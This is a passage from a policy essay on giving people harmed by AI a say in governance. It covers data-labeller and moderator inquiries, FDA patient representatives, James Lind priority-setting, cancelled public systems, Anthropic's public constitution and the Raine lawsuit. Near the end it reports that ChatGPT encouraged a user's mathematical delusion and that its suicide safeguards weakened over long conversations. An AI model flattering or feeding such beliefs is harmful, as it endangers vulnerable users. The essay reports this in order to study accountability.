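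4. **Using it.** The project published the pieces for anyone to reuse, with the workers as authors and owners, and helped those who wanted to campaign on their findings.

The 25 workers produced 21 works, among them reports, podcasts, comics and documentaries.

Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram in Germany for the outsourcing company Telus Digital made a podcast. They adapted a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, added topics such as work-life balance and whether moderation should become a recognised profession, and used the questions to interview colleagues. All three had signed strict secrecy agreements but decided to name Telus and Meta. To protect them, the organisers used pseudonyms and distorted their voices, and the group recorded in German because their accents in English might have given them away. Miceli later read the moderators'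 demands aloud at a hearing of the European Parliament.

Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated Facebook content at Sama, investigated what happened to migrant women there. She had joined with three colleagues, but they disagreed about the subject and worked separately. Ranta interviewed female co-workers about sexual violence and about depending on an employer for a visa, then turned the interviews into an illustrated booklet. Hearing these accounts retraumatised her, and the organisers hired a therapist for her and the other researchers, which Miceli wishes they had done earlier. Ranta also learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers, mostly women, were stranded in Nairobi. She and the organisers raised money that got 11 women home.

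### What workers reported about their jobs

Ranta and the German moderators mainly investigated how companies treat workers. Miceli and colleagues say most of the others did too, and list wage theft, insecurity, psychological harm and the exploitation of migrants among the main subjects.

Pidoux and colleagues collected evidence on the same problems in Africa. Five of the paper's eight writers sit on the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union, and the other three are academics who also work for a data-rights organisation. Over seven months, the group mapped the industry and designed a survey. Union members knew which companies did data work under other names, including some that describe themselves only as call centres. The group identified 17 firms, which together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and mostly serve North American and European clients.

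The map is useful for seeing who does the work and for whom, but its employee numbers are unreliable. For example, it lists more than three million employees for Africashore, which is more than Walmart employs.

The union then sent the questionnaire through its own network and received 81 responses. Sixty-three people answered a question about problems at work:

| Problem | Share who reported it |
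|---|---|
| Low pay | 89% |
| High emotional stress | 86% |
| Fear of reprisal for speaking up | 83% |
| Lack of psychological support | 75% |
| Strict confidentiality agreements | 67% |
| Unclear job expectations and guidelines | 63% |

Of the 58 respondents who answered a question on pay, 72 per cent earned $500 a month or less, compared with Kenya's national average of $590. Most of those who answered a question on hours worked more than eight a day, although fewer than half had contracts for those hours.

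These percentages are not representative of African data workers in general, because the union recruited the respondents, 83 per cent were out of work, and most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory and note that there is no official register of data workers to sample from. But the reports of problems are well supported. Workers describe the same problems in court filings and in inquiries from several countries, and Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, independently found a "broader culture of fear" at Sama.

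Secrecy and fear of reprisal also affect people who don't do this work. A labeller may notice that an instruction makes no sense, or that a filter misses threats in her language, but telling anyone outside the company may break her contract. She may not tell her manager if she fears losing her job.

### What workers reported about the systems

Poor labels can make a safety filter fail, depending on the kind of error. Suppose 100 tired workers each mislabel a few passages at random. With enough passages, the mistakes partly cancel out, and the filter may still work well. But if a vague rule leads all 100 to label only explicit threats as dangerous, the filter will learn to let veiled threats through, and more labels of the same kind will not help.

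According to a document seen by TIME, a Sama worker on the OpenAI contract asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if a character resists sex at first and later appears to take part. The document recorded no reply. This shows that labellers could spot a gap in the instructions, but not how often they did or whether it affected ChatGPT. The 63 per cent in the union's survey who complained of unclear expectations were mostly social media moderators, and the survey question covered their jobs in general as well as labelling rules.

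More evidence about languages and local knowledge comes from Facebook, not a frontier model. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former Sama moderator, investigated moderation during the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. According to Miceli's summary, Gebrekidan found that social media companies hired too few moderators and neglected their mental health, which made it impossible to contain the hate. One victim was Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook users called him a "snake" and accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. In November 2021 a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. A reviewer who did not know the conflict might have taken "snake" for an ordinary insult.

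His son and two other petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya. They want the company to hire enough moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge, and to stop promoting hateful posts. The High Court has agreed to hear the case, partly because Sama was reviewing content in Nairobi when they filed it. A hearing on whether they could add new evidence was due on 12 November 2026.

Others noticed the problem too. Ethiopian organisations that reported dangerous posts to Facebook complained about its response, and internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, supported similar criticism. This agreement makes Gebrekidan's account more credible, but it also makes the case weaker evidence that moderators see what everyone else misses.

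There is little evidence that rushing makes labels worse. One former manager told Pidoux and colleagues that he had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. On a nine-hour shift, that leaves about ten minutes per task, which could be plenty for a short post but too little for a long video. Yasser Alrayes in Syria and a worker in Brazil who uses the name Ruba made films about the pressures of labelling. Miceli wrote that these films showed a link between poor conditions, insufficient training and the quality of training data. Their accounts make the link plausible, but she gives no error rates.

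To measure the effect, a developer could take 1,000 passages that workers had labelled under normal conditions, have well-trained people label them again without time pressure, and count the differences. It could then train one filter on each set of labels and compare what the filters missed. Developers have the data needed to do this, but most workers have no right to take it out of the office.

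The clearest recent case of workers exposing a product's fault came through journalists rather than the Inquiry. In February 2026, Sama employees told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to help Meta's AI interpret it. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, the footage showed people having sex, using the toilet and handling their bank details. British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations. Meta must have known that people were watching the recordings, since it had commissioned the labelling, but the workers could tell users and regulators what the recordings showed.

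Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama rejected this, and a Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta ended the contract because employees had spoken out. A Spanish union makes a similar allegation about Telus, which laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after losing its Meta contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of them had already begun legal action over pay, although the main unions had agreed to the layoffs. Neither allegation is proven, but workers who hear about such cases may well keep quiet about the next fault they find.

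### Limits of the Inquiry, and the organisers' reply

The Inquiry recruited only workers who were already organising, so labellers who liked their jobs, or who disliked them but avoided unions, had little chance of being included. The Inquiry's organisers argue that experienced campaigners have the knowledge and contacts to handle the risks of speaking out. That is a good reason to recruit them, given the secrecy agreements and dismissals, but their inquiries cannot show how common a problem is because they may not be typical of other workers.

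The project is also openly political. Its organisers want research to build workers' power, and Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* claims that only workers are "fully knowledgeable" about data work and their struggles in it. That is close to the strong form of standpoint theory, which most of the theory's defenders reject. A labeller may know every flaw in her instructions without knowing how engineers use her labels. Miceli and colleagues answer that no research method is neutral, and that conventional studies serve academics' careers. They also acknowledge that one community researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made them ask whether they had been assuming that all workers would share their politics.

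Nobody has tested the Inquiry against another method, for example by sending professional interviewers or auditors into the same workplaces and comparing the findings. Colleagues may tell a fellow moderator things they would hide from a stranger, but they may also tell her what they think the campaign needs. The organisers judge the project mainly by the women who got home, testimony at the European Parliament, and support for a new association of data labellers in Kenya. Miceli acknowledges that it did not fix data work or change the AI industry. She values it because workers could investigate their own exploitation and decide what to do with the findings, a benefit that would remain even if an outside researcher could have found the same things.

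## How do the ways of involving harmed people compare?

Many arrangements for involving harmed people either include them early with little power or give them power late. Amsterdam's council advised early on Smart Check but could not stop it. The Kenyan moderators can seek a court order against Meta, but only after the work has harmed them.

Medicine has more experience than AI does of involving affected people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts trained patients on committees that advise it about new drugs. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance (2021) has published a guidebook on how patients, carers and clinicians can jointly rank unanswered questions in medical research. The table compares these two methods with five others.

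| Form and example | Who chooses the people | Stage | Information | Pay and protection | Power to change or stop | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council (Amsterdam) | The city, mostly from clients and groups representing them | Design, after the decision to build | What officials present | Up to the city | Advice only | City must consider the advice |
| Trained representative on an expert body (US drug regulation) | The agency, from applicants | Mainly before approval | Confidential files | Salary for meetings, travel costs | Vote on drug committees, but the agency decides | Patients have complained of not learning their effect |
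| Joint priority-setting (British medical research) | A steering group that aims for balance | Before anyone funds the research | Published evidence | Travel costs; pay is optional | Equal say in the ranking, none over funding | None for funders |
| Community-led research (Data Workers' Inquiry) | Organisers, by word of mouth | Usually after harm | What workers and their colleagues know | €35 an hour, legal checks, pseudonyms | Control of the research, none over the system | None |
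| Oversight board with legal powers (Oakland) | Elected officials | Before purchase, then every year | Policies and reports that departments must file | Unpaid | Recommends; the council decides, and anyone can sue | Council must vote on new technology |
| Complaint and incident reporting (Dutch ombudsman) | People come forward themselves | After harm | Complainants have little, but an ombudsman can ask for more | Usually none | Can prompt an investigation, rarely an order | An ombudsman normally replies; an incident database may not |
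| Lawsuits and testimony (Kenya) | Claimants and their lawyers | After harm | Courts can order disclosure | Compensation only for winners; employers may retaliate | A court can order a halt | The defendant must answer and the judge must rule |

Other bodies of the same kind may do better or worse than these examples. Oakland's commission, for instance, can only make recommendations, while the inspector general in Los Angeles could search police databases.

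People whom no official would have picked can still file complaints or lawsuits, provided they know that a system harmed them and, for a lawsuit, can find a lawyer. In the other forms, somebody selects the participants, and an organisation making that choice may well prefer agreeable critics. Joint priority-setting happens earliest, before anyone has decided what to study.

Paying participants is easier than protecting them. A cancer patient who criticises a drug is unlikely to lose her job over it, so the medical models of involvement were not designed to deal with retaliation. A panel that included data workers would need to offer them legal protection as well as a fee, because they are bound by secrecy agreements and fear dismissal.

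The last column would be the easiest to improve. If a developer had to publish its reasons for rejecting advice, it would still make the decisions, but outsiders could see whether it had taken the advice seriously.

### How AIDS activists gained a role in drug trials

The FDA's programme grew out of the AIDS epidemic. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American activists, most without scientific training, came to influence the trials that tested AIDS drugs. In the mid-1980s they mainly wanted the FDA to approve experimental drugs faster. By the end of the decade they had turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials, because faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve. Demonstrations at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 and the NIH's in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people.

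Patients knew about rule-breaking in the trials that researchers could not see in their own data. To isolate a drug's effect, researchers preferred similar patients who had taken no other medicines. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Activists reported that some patients lied to get into trials and that others secretly took extra medicines once they were in, so the trials' restrictions were helping to make the data unreliable.

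Experts were already arguing about how strict trials should be. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variety of ordinary medical practice. Activists took the pragmatic side, found allies among doctors and biostatisticians, and helped win broader entry criteria, more diverse participants and permission for patients to take other medicines. The patients pointed out how people behaved in trials, but specialists had already worked out much of the remedy.

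The activists also had to persuade researchers to listen, and Epstein identified four ways they did it. They learned the language of medical science, presented themselves as the organised voice of patients, combined moral arguments with methodological ones, and took sides in existing scientific disputes. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to his group contained inaccuracies he would have punished a medical student for, but that Harrington later became an important contributor.

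The activists also had leverage, because a trial fails if too few patients enrol or if participants ignore the rules, so researchers needed their cooperation. A benefit claimant has no such leverage over a city that already has her file. Data workers have a little, because developers need their labels, but an outsourcing firm can often replace them.

The AIDS activists who gained the most influence were mainly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist who later trained as a doctor told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As the leaders became experts, they grew distant from other members, and some came to support the stricter trials they had once opposed. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted them. They may have changed their minds because they had learned more about trials, but a patient who had joined to fight the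 strict rules could reasonably have felt abandoned.

### How the FDA's patient representatives work

In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, Lenhart (2026) traces the FDA's patient representative programme to an AIDS office that began involving patients in 1988. The first patient representative joined an advisory committee in 1993. Congress wrote patient involvement into law in 2012, and the FDA now has more than 200 representatives.

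According to the FDA, a representative must be an adult US citizen with personal experience of the disease, as a patient or main carer. Representatives must also know about most treatment options, be willing to speak in public, and be able to stay objective while representing other patients' concerns. The agency trains the people it selects and usually appoints them as special government employees, a status for people who serve temporarily while keeping another job. This appointment allows them to see confidential information.

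Representatives receive the briefing papers two or three weeks before a meeting. The FDA pays them a salary for the meeting itself and covers travel for those who live more than 50 miles away. They can vote on committees that review drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources), but not on medical device panels. They serve four-year terms, during which some attend several meetings a year and others are never needed.

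Representatives mostly help the agency judge what the evidence means for patients. An older FDA brochure gives the example of asking whether the fatigue a drug causes would limit its usefulness to patients. FDA staff quoted by Lenhart describe the representatives' views as "a value judgment overlay" on evidence from clinical trials, but also credit them with raising questions nobody else would have. Their role is closer to risk prioritisation than to risk identification, though it includes some of both. *What Can We Learn from Patient Input at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* (Rand and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) points to a related tension in the committees' public hearings, where patients talk about their own experience of a drug but members are supposed to judge it on clinical evidence.

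Representatives are subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as other committee members. FDA screens them before they start work, and shares in an affected company count as a financial interest. FDA's *Special Government Employees (SGEs) Resources* requires ethics training and a financial disclosure every year, even if the member's committee has not met. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, calls for more transparency about how FDA decides what counts as a conflict.

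These rules would cause problems more often in AI than in medicine, because many people harmed by AI have a financial interest that comes from the harm itself. A moderator who is suing Meta, for example, would probably have to stay out of any decision about Meta, even though she may be one of the few people willing to speak about the company. One solution would be to let her give evidence but not vote.

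Reserving a seat for a group also does not guarantee that the group will be represented. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports complaints that many of the FDA's consumer seats, which are separate from its patient seats, were vacant or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups.

### The proposal to copy the programme for AI

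In her June 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, Lenhart proposed "decision subject representatives" for AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a housing voucher. The representatives would be people subject to these decisions, not all of whom would have been harmed.

Lenhart addressed her recommendations to three institutions:

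- The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, would consult representatives when it identifies a system's risks, tests it before purchase and monitors it afterwards.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would bring them into meetings on draft standards for particular uses of AI and let them suggest changes to the text.
- Congress would write the programme into new AI laws, with wording based on the 2012 act.

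The representatives' tasks would resemble those of patients at the FDA. Patients advise on how much risk is worth taking to relieve symptoms and help define adverse events. Decision subjects would advise on acceptable error rates and help define AI incidents and how people should report them. Agencies would find representatives through job centres, libraries and community groups, train them, and prepare them for meetings where academics and industry experts might intimidate them.

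The proposal would give representatives little say over frontier AI safety. Lenhart argued that they would be most useful for AI in a specific setting, such as hiring or education, and less suited to general standards. NIST's first two drafts under the process she wants to use are general, one on testing AI and the other on documenting it. The proposal mostly wouldn't cover a frontier model until somebody used it to choose job applicants or tenants. Finding harmed people would also be harder than in medicine, because patients usually know they are taking a drug, while a rejected applicant may not know software scored her.

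Procurement is also a late stage to ask whether an agency needs an AI system at all. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges state governments to settle that question first, and van der Vliet and her colleagues in Amsterdam would probably have agreed.

A smaller scheme for AI already exists in American health care. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel of 14 patients who receive training in AI and meet in monthly focus groups to discuss the ethics of individual tools. Ethicists study the transcripts and combine what they learn with the views of clinicians and developers. Patients therefore don't need to master technical papers, but the ethicists decide which of the patients' points matter.

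### How the James Lind method works

The FDA involves patients late in a drug's development, after a company has chosen what to study. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative founded in 2004, works on that earlier choice. Its founders thought that companies and academics were neglecting questions that mattered to patients and their clinicians. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, counted more than 150 of the Alliance's partnerships, each for one condition or area of care.

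A partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months to agree its priorities:

1. **Set up.** About 12 patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group, which meets monthly with a neutral adviser in the chair. They agree the scope and publish a protocol.
2. **Gather questions.** A survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer. The group also searches existing studies for gaps.
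3. **Sort them.** An information specialist removes questions that are out of scope and merges similar ones, keeping a record that links each summary question to the original replies.
4. **Check the evidence.** The specialist compares the list with existing research, and the group drops any question that reliable studies have already answered.
5. **Shorten the list.** A second survey typically cuts 40 to 70 questions to between 20 and 30.
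6. **Rank the rest.** Between 12 and 30 people meet for a day, usually in three mixed groups. Each group ranks every question, and the facilitators add up the ranks. Participants then change groups, rank the questions again and agree a top ten together, voting if they cannot reach consensus.
7. **Publish and persuade.** The partnership publishes its list and tries to interest researchers and funders.

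Adding up ranks favours questions that everyone considers fairly important. Suppose the three groups rank question A second, fourth and ninth, for a total of 15, and question B first, first and fourteenth, for a total of 16. The lowest total wins, so A places above B even though two of the three groups ranked B first. Reshuffling the groups gives B's supporters a chance to explain it to people who ranked it low.

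The James Lind Alliance bars drug companies and researchers who do not treat patients from voting, reasoning that they may have an interest in the result and already have other ways to influence research. This is almost the reverse of frontier AI safety, where developers write their own frameworks and outsiders comment.

The last step is the weak point, because funders do not have to pay for anything on the list. Staley, Crowe and colleagues noted that few studies had looked at what happens to priorities after a partnership agrees on them. Some partnerships continue working after they agree on a top ten. The one on cystic fibrosis ran more surveys and focus groups, asked the community to rank eight specific ideas for trials, and asked patients how likely they would be to take part.

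Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, warned that uncertainties in the process may affect the ranking. For instance, an information specialist who merges two questions can turn two modest priorities into one strong one. Outsiders can check such choices in the published record, but they would have to read a long spreadsheet.

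### An invented example: choosing tests for a frontier model

Suppose a government institute can afford ten extra tests of a frontier model each year and uses the James Lind method to choose them. In this invented example, people harmed by earlier AI systems take the place of patients. Professionals who deal with the consequences of failures, such as benefits caseworkers, nurses and cyberattack response teams, take the place of clinicians. The developer's engineers can answer questions but cannot vote.

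| Step | What happens | Where secrecy gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up | Six harmed people and six professionals agree to cover any serious failure of next year's model | Hardly at all |
| 2. Gather questions | 800 people send in 1,500 questions. One claimant asks why a chatbot left her proof of rent out of a summary of her case | Data workers may break confidentiality agreements by replying |
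| 3. Sort them | A specialist merges them into 60, including "Does the model omit evidence in a person's favour when it summarises a case?" | The specialist must remove any details that would help someone cause harm |
| 4. Check the evidence | Existing tests answer 15 questions, leaving 45 | Only staff with security clearance can read the results of weapons tests |
| 5. Shorten the list | 600 people cut the list to 24 | They judge questions about weapons without knowing what earlier tests found |
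| 6. Rank the rest | 12 harmed people and 12 professionals agree a top ten | Facilitators cannot share classified background with them |
| 7. Publish and reply | The institute announces which tests it will run and explains any refusals | It may have to withhold some reasons and results |

Harmed people can contribute to steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 without seeing hazardous information. They depend most on others in step 4, the evidence check. If cleared staff say that an earlier test has settled a question about pathogens, the steering group has to accept that without checking it.

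The institute could avoid the problem by letting cleared specialists choose the weapons tests and giving those tests a separate budget. But someone would still have to decide how to divide the money between the budgets, and that may be the most important decision about priorities. Alternatively, the institute could vet a few representatives, as the FDA does before showing its own representatives confidential files. Security clearance is usually harder to get than access to a drug company's data, though, and a citizenship rule like the FDA's would exclude Kenyan moderators.

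A third option is for cleared staff to publish a short, safe summary of each hazardous question, such as "earlier tests found a serious problem that nobody has fixed". To rank a danger, participants need to know how bad it is, but not how to create it. They would still rely on officials to describe the danger fairly, so it would help if an independent reviewer with clearance checked the summaries.

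If the process takes 12 to 18 months, a yearly agenda would be out of date before anyone had agreed on it. A permanent steering group could accept questions all year and repeat only the later steps, but harmed people would have to commit for longer.

### What stopped 61 public-sector systems

A good process matters less if nobody acts on its results. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) studied 61 automated systems that governments had cancelled, paused or banned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts for examples in 2020, searched news reports and official documents, and examined 12 cases in more detail. The table gives the seven most common factors behind the decisions, and many systems had more than one.

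| Factor | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Lawsuits by harmed people were rarer than the figure for legal action suggests. In nine of the 19 cases, the legal action was a city council's vote to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Public authorities or officials brought another three. The remaining seven or so were class actions by harmed people and cases brought by unions and civil liberties groups. Some of these were important, including the case against Robodebt.

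The factors also worked together. After journalists reported that police were using Clearview AI's facial recognition product, Canadian privacy commissioners used their authority to investigate the company, which then told them it would stop offering the product in Canada. Harmed people can start such a sequence by talking to a reporter or a lawyer, but Redden and colleagues did not count how often this happened. They also had no separate category for advisory councils, so their figures cannot show whether councils ever helped to stop a system.

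Of the 43 systems that governments had begun to develop or use, three were stopped during development, nine after a pilot, and 31 only after the government had put them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that governments adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition. Of the 31 systems stopped after they were in use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Robodebt ran for nearly four years and harmed thousands of people.

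These numbers do not show which kind of pressure works best, because the researchers looked only at systems that had been stopped. If civil society groups had protested against 260 systems and helped to stop 26, their success rate would be 10 per cent, but if they had protested against only 30, it would be 87 per cent. News searches are also more likely to find publicised cases than systems that an agency dropped quietly.

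Still, doubts about effectiveness contributed to half of the decisions, more than twice as many as official concerns about privacy, fairness or bias did. Harmed people who want to stop a system may therefore benefit from collecting evidence that it doesn't work as intended, as Robodebt's claimants did with their payslips. Frontier developers may be harder to influence than governments, which answer to voters and can cancel a contract. A company's decision to withdraw its product played a part in only three of the 61 cases.

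## Have harmed people changed what frontier AI developers work on?

Outsiders have tried to influence frontier developers mainly by giving their views when invited or by suing. Developers mostly invited samples of the general public, while the lawsuits came from chatbot users who had suffered breakdowns and parents whose children had died. Developers made larger changes after the lawsuits than after the consultations. But OpenAI, the main defendant, says it had already begun work on several of those changes, so the timing does not show that the lawsuits caused them.

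### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and learns to prefer the answers that fit. Company staff chose the original principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested having members of the public choose them instead.

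For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. They wrote that people whom AI disproportionately harms are well placed to recognise harms, but they did not seek out such people.

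Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicate, offensive, unintelligible and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. It classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. Participants could therefore influence how a chatbot answered, but not what Anthropic built or tested.

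Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

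This scoring stops a large group from overruling a smaller one that votes differently, but it does less for a few people who know something the others don't. Suppose one participant had lost her benefits because a chatbot left evidence out of her case file, and she proposed a rule against it. The rule would need the agreement of about 85 per cent of each group, and almost none of them would have experienced the problem. They might well agree, because the rule sounds sensible, but a rule about a more unusual problem would probably fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, makes a similar criticism. It welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it involves a kind of majority rule.

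The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found a barely significant difference in the models' harmfulness, but Huang and colleagues labelled the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

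The model trained on the public's principles was for research only. However, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its commercial models. That principle came from a sample of the public, not from a group chosen because AI had harmed them. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

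### What other developers asked

Other developers' exercises before 2025 reached different people, though none selected them for having been harmed by AI.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the developer asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants, 2023–24 | Ten outside teams, which consulted various publics | How could people jointly decide the rules for AI? | Prototypes, and a new OpenAI team to collect public input |
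| Google DeepMind's STELA | Members of underserved groups in the United States | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Proposed rules to compare with developers' own |
| Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable | Specialists in law, education and social justice | What harms might Google's research and products cause? | Advice to Google's staff |
| Meta's community forums | Thousands of people in many countries | How should chatbots behave, for example in romantic relationships? | Published opinion polls |

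OpenAI's grants had the clearest follow-up. In August 2025 the company published a survey of more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. STELA came closest to consulting harmed people, because it sought out groups that technology companies often neglect. The roundtable's members were mostly advocates and professionals.

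Meta's forums show the limits of asking many people a general question. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, praised their scale but argued that such exercises produce abstract answers and may dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake. She wanted developers to start with those most likely to be harmed. The forums had discussed chatbot romance in general, but in August 2025 Reuters reported, from a leaked document, that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages only after the reporters asked about them.

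Companies have often invited participation for their own reasons. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) recounts that American corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost, without requiring that the workers who took part benefit. Six of the seven people who wrote the paper worked at Google or DeepMind, so the warning came partly from inside the industry.

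### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's response

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if the company was not careless. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

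OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day. It had planned to wait until after its next major update, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to publish sooner. It admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its early work had focused on self-harm. ChatGPT could still encourage other dangerous beliefs, for instance if a user who had not slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock.

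A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and set out a 120-day plan for other changes. On 16 September, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died after long conversations with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI. The same day, OpenAI announced it would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those who seemed to be under 18. It introduced the parental controls before the end of the month.

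The change most relevant to agenda-setting came on 27 October, when OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. In these tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm, another model checks the answers for content that breaks company policy. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced the additions and said it would test future models for both.

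OpenAI also reported large improvements. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27 per cent of the time and the October version 92 per cent. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the first figure does not describe ordinary use. It also wrote the standards and automated the marking. Clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from an older model, GPT-4o. This is still a substantial improvement, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

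### Did the lawsuit cause the changes?

OpenAI says that much of this work began before the Raines sued.

| Change | When OpenAI announced it | Evidence of earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards in long conversations | 26 August 2025 | OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" |
| Parental controls | Plan on 26 August, deadline on 2 September | OpenAI said it began building features for families earlier in 2025 |
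| Expert council | Plan on 26 August, members on 14 October | OpenAI said it began convening experts earlier in 2025 |
| New standard tests | 27 October | GPT-5's launch document mentioned work on better benchmarks for distress |

Most of this evidence comes from statements OpenAI made after the Raine family sued, when it had reason to show that it was already acting. The last row is stronger evidence because the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) refers to a plan OpenAI published with GPT-5 in early August, nearly three weeks before the lawsuit. The Raines' complaint therefore cannot have started that work. Other harmed people may have prompted it, since Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024 and newspapers had been reporting on chatbot delusions for months.

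OpenAI also had usage data that no family could provide. From a sample of its traffic, it estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent, including some of the same users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15 per cent of 900 million is 1.35 million.

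But OpenAI did not always act on the data it had. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent weeks in 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. After the delusion broke, he repeatedly reported it to OpenAI, with excerpts from the conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the case, told Fortune (2025) that the replies were largely generic or misdirected. Support staff offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the company's safety team, apparently because of OpenAI's own procedures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of employees who could not keep up with disturbing messages.

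OpenAI credited clinicians and usage data for the October changes and did not mention the lawsuits. This omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits were irrelevant, because a company defending itself in court has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs. However, OpenAI's own explanation for publishing early, in August, is good evidence that harmed people affected the timing.

The lawsuit and the publicity around it probably made OpenAI act faster, especially on parental controls, for which it set a public deadline within a week. They are less likely to have given OpenAI the idea for the new tests or the council, but they may have affected how many staff worked on these projects and how much the tests covered. Internal emails and plans could settle this, and the families' lawyers may obtain some of them through the courts.

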